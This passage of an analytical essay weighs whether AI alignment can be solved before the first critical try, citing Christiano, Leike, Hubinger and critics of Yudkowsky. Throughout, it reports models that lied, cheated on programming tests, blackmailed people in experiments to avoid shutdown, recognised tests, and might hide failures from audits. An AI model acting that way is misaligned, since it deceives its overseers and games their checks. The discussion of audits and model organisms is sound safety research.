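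Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn from earlier failures. They can experiment on weaker models, which he thinks leaves the scientific problem not much harder than usual. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes succeed the first time, as with the Moon landing, after practising in similar situations where less was at stake. He thinks the main worry is whether AI allows that kind of practice. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes a hopeful comment by Sam Marks that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Models that write "this may be a test" in their reasoning have been giving researchers a similar chance to learn before the critical try.

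Yudkowsky himself writes that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. The two sides disagree mostly about how well that information carries over to stronger ones, which depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book assumes a sharp threshold between AI too weak to matter and AI too strong to control. *Contra Collier on IABIED* calls the pessimists' case plausible, though not certain, even without a sudden jump. If progress is gradual, developers would make many attempts at aligning systems only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one, but they might not know until afterwards which attempt was the critical one.

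Early warnings also help only people who can act on them, as If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* argues. Developers may know that a model deceives people without knowing how to stop it. Adler objects that a plan to detect misalignment and switch the system off must itself work the first time it matters, but he says he is torn, since he feels it should be possible to add some safety this way. Several safeguards are better than one, provided that a single problem, like the fire at Browns Ferry, does not defeat them all.

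### Leike's case for optimism

Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, wrote *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. The subtitle adds that it increasingly looks solvable.

Leike had been nervous in early 2025. Developers were using much more reinforcement learning, and the resulting models lied, cheated on programming tests and, in experiments, blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than Anthropic's models from May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved as well. Leike's evidence comes mainly from automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result.

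Leike was most encouraged by how simple the fixes were. To stop models from doing things like blackmail, Anthropic added some targeted training examples and exercises. The behaviour fell to almost zero in Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there when he wrote. He considered whether the models were behaving well only because they recognised the tests. But when Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, the model became both less aware and less misaligned, so awareness cannot explain all of the improvement.

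This is good evidence that ordinary work can solve known problems, although Leike was judging his own company's models and called the audits very imperfect. It is weaker evidence about problems that nobody has named, because someone has to think of the scenarios in an audit. Eight months later, Anthropic found misalignment that its pre-release checks had missed. Leike also says, and Hubinger agrees, that the work so far has been "on easy mode" because people can still understand what models do.

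Leike's post describes a hidden obstacle that his own team met. The team spent much of 2025 trying to supervise difficult tasks that have no clear right answer, but made little progress and was not sure why.

### Would good values cover the unlisted cases?

A developer doesn't need to list every situation if a model has learned what people care about and applies it everywhere. The clinic never gave its receptionists a rule for every odd request, because it could rely on their judgement. Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares think language models can learn values in much the same way, and *IABIED Book Review* collects their arguments. The critics argue that human values appear throughout the text models learn from, and that these values cannot be very complicated because nearly everyone in a society shares and understands them.

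The critics also object to the argument that a random goal would almost certainly be bad, because a similar argument would prove that neural networks can't learn. For any set of data, countless formulas fit every point and predict the next one badly, yet networks regularly learn formulas that predict well. Training does not choose at random, so counting the bad possibilities is little help in estimating how often training produces one.

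If the critics are right, most edge cases will never become subproblems. But a model can understand what people value without acting on it. Training can also generalise in the wrong direction, as it does in emergent misalignment. Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect capability to spread more reliably than good values. Training corrects a system's false beliefs when its predictions fail, but a system with a slightly wrong goal may do well on every example, so nothing corrects the goal. Researchers can measure how often this happens in practice, and Hubinger wants them to get better at predicting it.

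### Aligning only the next researcher

Developers could also shorten the list by aligning only an automated researcher and leaving the rest to it. Leike discussed OpenAI's version of this plan in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), and he still favoured the idea in *Alignment is not solved*. He argues that researchers can read and understand such a system's work because it is in their own field. If people could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, an AI of similar ability could too.

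By early 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the research code on Leike's team. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. Christiano predicted in 2022 that AI would be useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. He also argues that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it, so people could supervise an AI whose ideas they would not have had themselves.

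The plan would leave people fewer problems to solve without help, but the AI researcher would still have to solve the rest. The plan also depends on finding the important flaws in the AI's work. A commenter on Leike's post points out that human scientists correct one another because they make different mistakes, while thousands of copies of one model may all make the same one. Waymo's cars, for example, shared a mistake in handling traffic cones.

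Hubinger supports the plan but thinks people should still work on the hard parts now. Making the AI researcher trustworthy may require solving some of them first, and people who have never tried these problems will be poor judges of the AI's progress. There may also be too little time if companies are racing.

### Capability work has surprises too

Researchers who make AI more capable also run into work that nobody planned. Yudkowsky himself gives an example. Most neural networks once used a complicated function called a sigmoid to set how strongly each unit responds, which made networks with many layers hard to train. Researchers took decades to discover and adopt a much simpler function that works far better, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If hidden obstacles are common in all AI research, alignment may be no more prone to them than capability work. Obstacles that slow capability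 work also give alignment researchers more time.

The comparison leaves out that obstacles can be harder to notice in alignment than in capability research. When capability research fails, the model usually scores badly or doesn't work, much as the reactor at Hanford stopped. A failure of alignment can look like success for months, like a wrong dimension on a drawing. Christiano accepts this part of the pessimists' case. He expects that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, and so won't have to solve it until it is too late. He also notes that researchers usually choose problems they can only just solve, but they took up alignment because it was important, and nobody has made sure it can be solved.

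Alignment may therefore have no more hidden subproblems than capability research, but a larger share of them could stay hidden. Companies have strong reasons to fix failures that annoy customers, so the concern is greater for a model that pleases its users and would misbehave only in a situation nobody has tested.

### What would tell the two sides apart?

Anthropic, OpenAI and the other developers release several models a year, so they could collect evidence on much of this.

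| What to record | If alignment is especially prone | If it is not | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New failure modes in each generation of models | The number stays level or rises | The number falls, although people search just as hard | Models may hide failures, and researchers may split one failure into several |
| Share of new failures that someone had predicted | Low, or falling | High, or rising | A vague prediction fits almost anything |
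| Whether repairs last in later models | Old failures return as capability grows | Repairs last, or need only small changes | A model may simply have learned to recognise the old test |

A failure mode is a distinct way of going wrong, so a hundred cases of the same deception count as one. Nobody has published a record of failure modes over several generations of models. Leike's example favours the optimists on the last row, but it covered only about four months when he wrote. The repair for laziness in OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a less encouraging example.

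Researchers would also have to write down their predictions before each release, in enough detail that the results could prove them wrong. This would benefit both sides. *IABIED Book Review* reports the complaint that nobody can test Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, and Christiano has asked Yudkowsky for concrete predictions. With each new model, developers could check Yudkowsky's claim that problems may return after a first patch.

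The number of failures found still cannot reveal how many a model is hiding. Hubinger recommends the use of model organisms, which Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* compares to the fruit flies that biologists study. Researchers deliberately give a model a known form of misalignment, then see whether they can detect or repair it. This also suggests a way to estimate what an audit misses:

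estimated number of natural flaws = natural flaws found × planted flaws / planted flaws found

Suppose one team plants ten flaws in a model, and a second team, which doesn't know what they are, finds six of them along with twelve that nobody planted. If natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 natural flaws, of which about eight are still hidden. By repeating this for every generation of models, researchers could distinguish between having few flaws left to find and models getting better at hiding them. But people can plant only flaws they have thought of, and if the natural ones are harder to find, the estimate will be too low.
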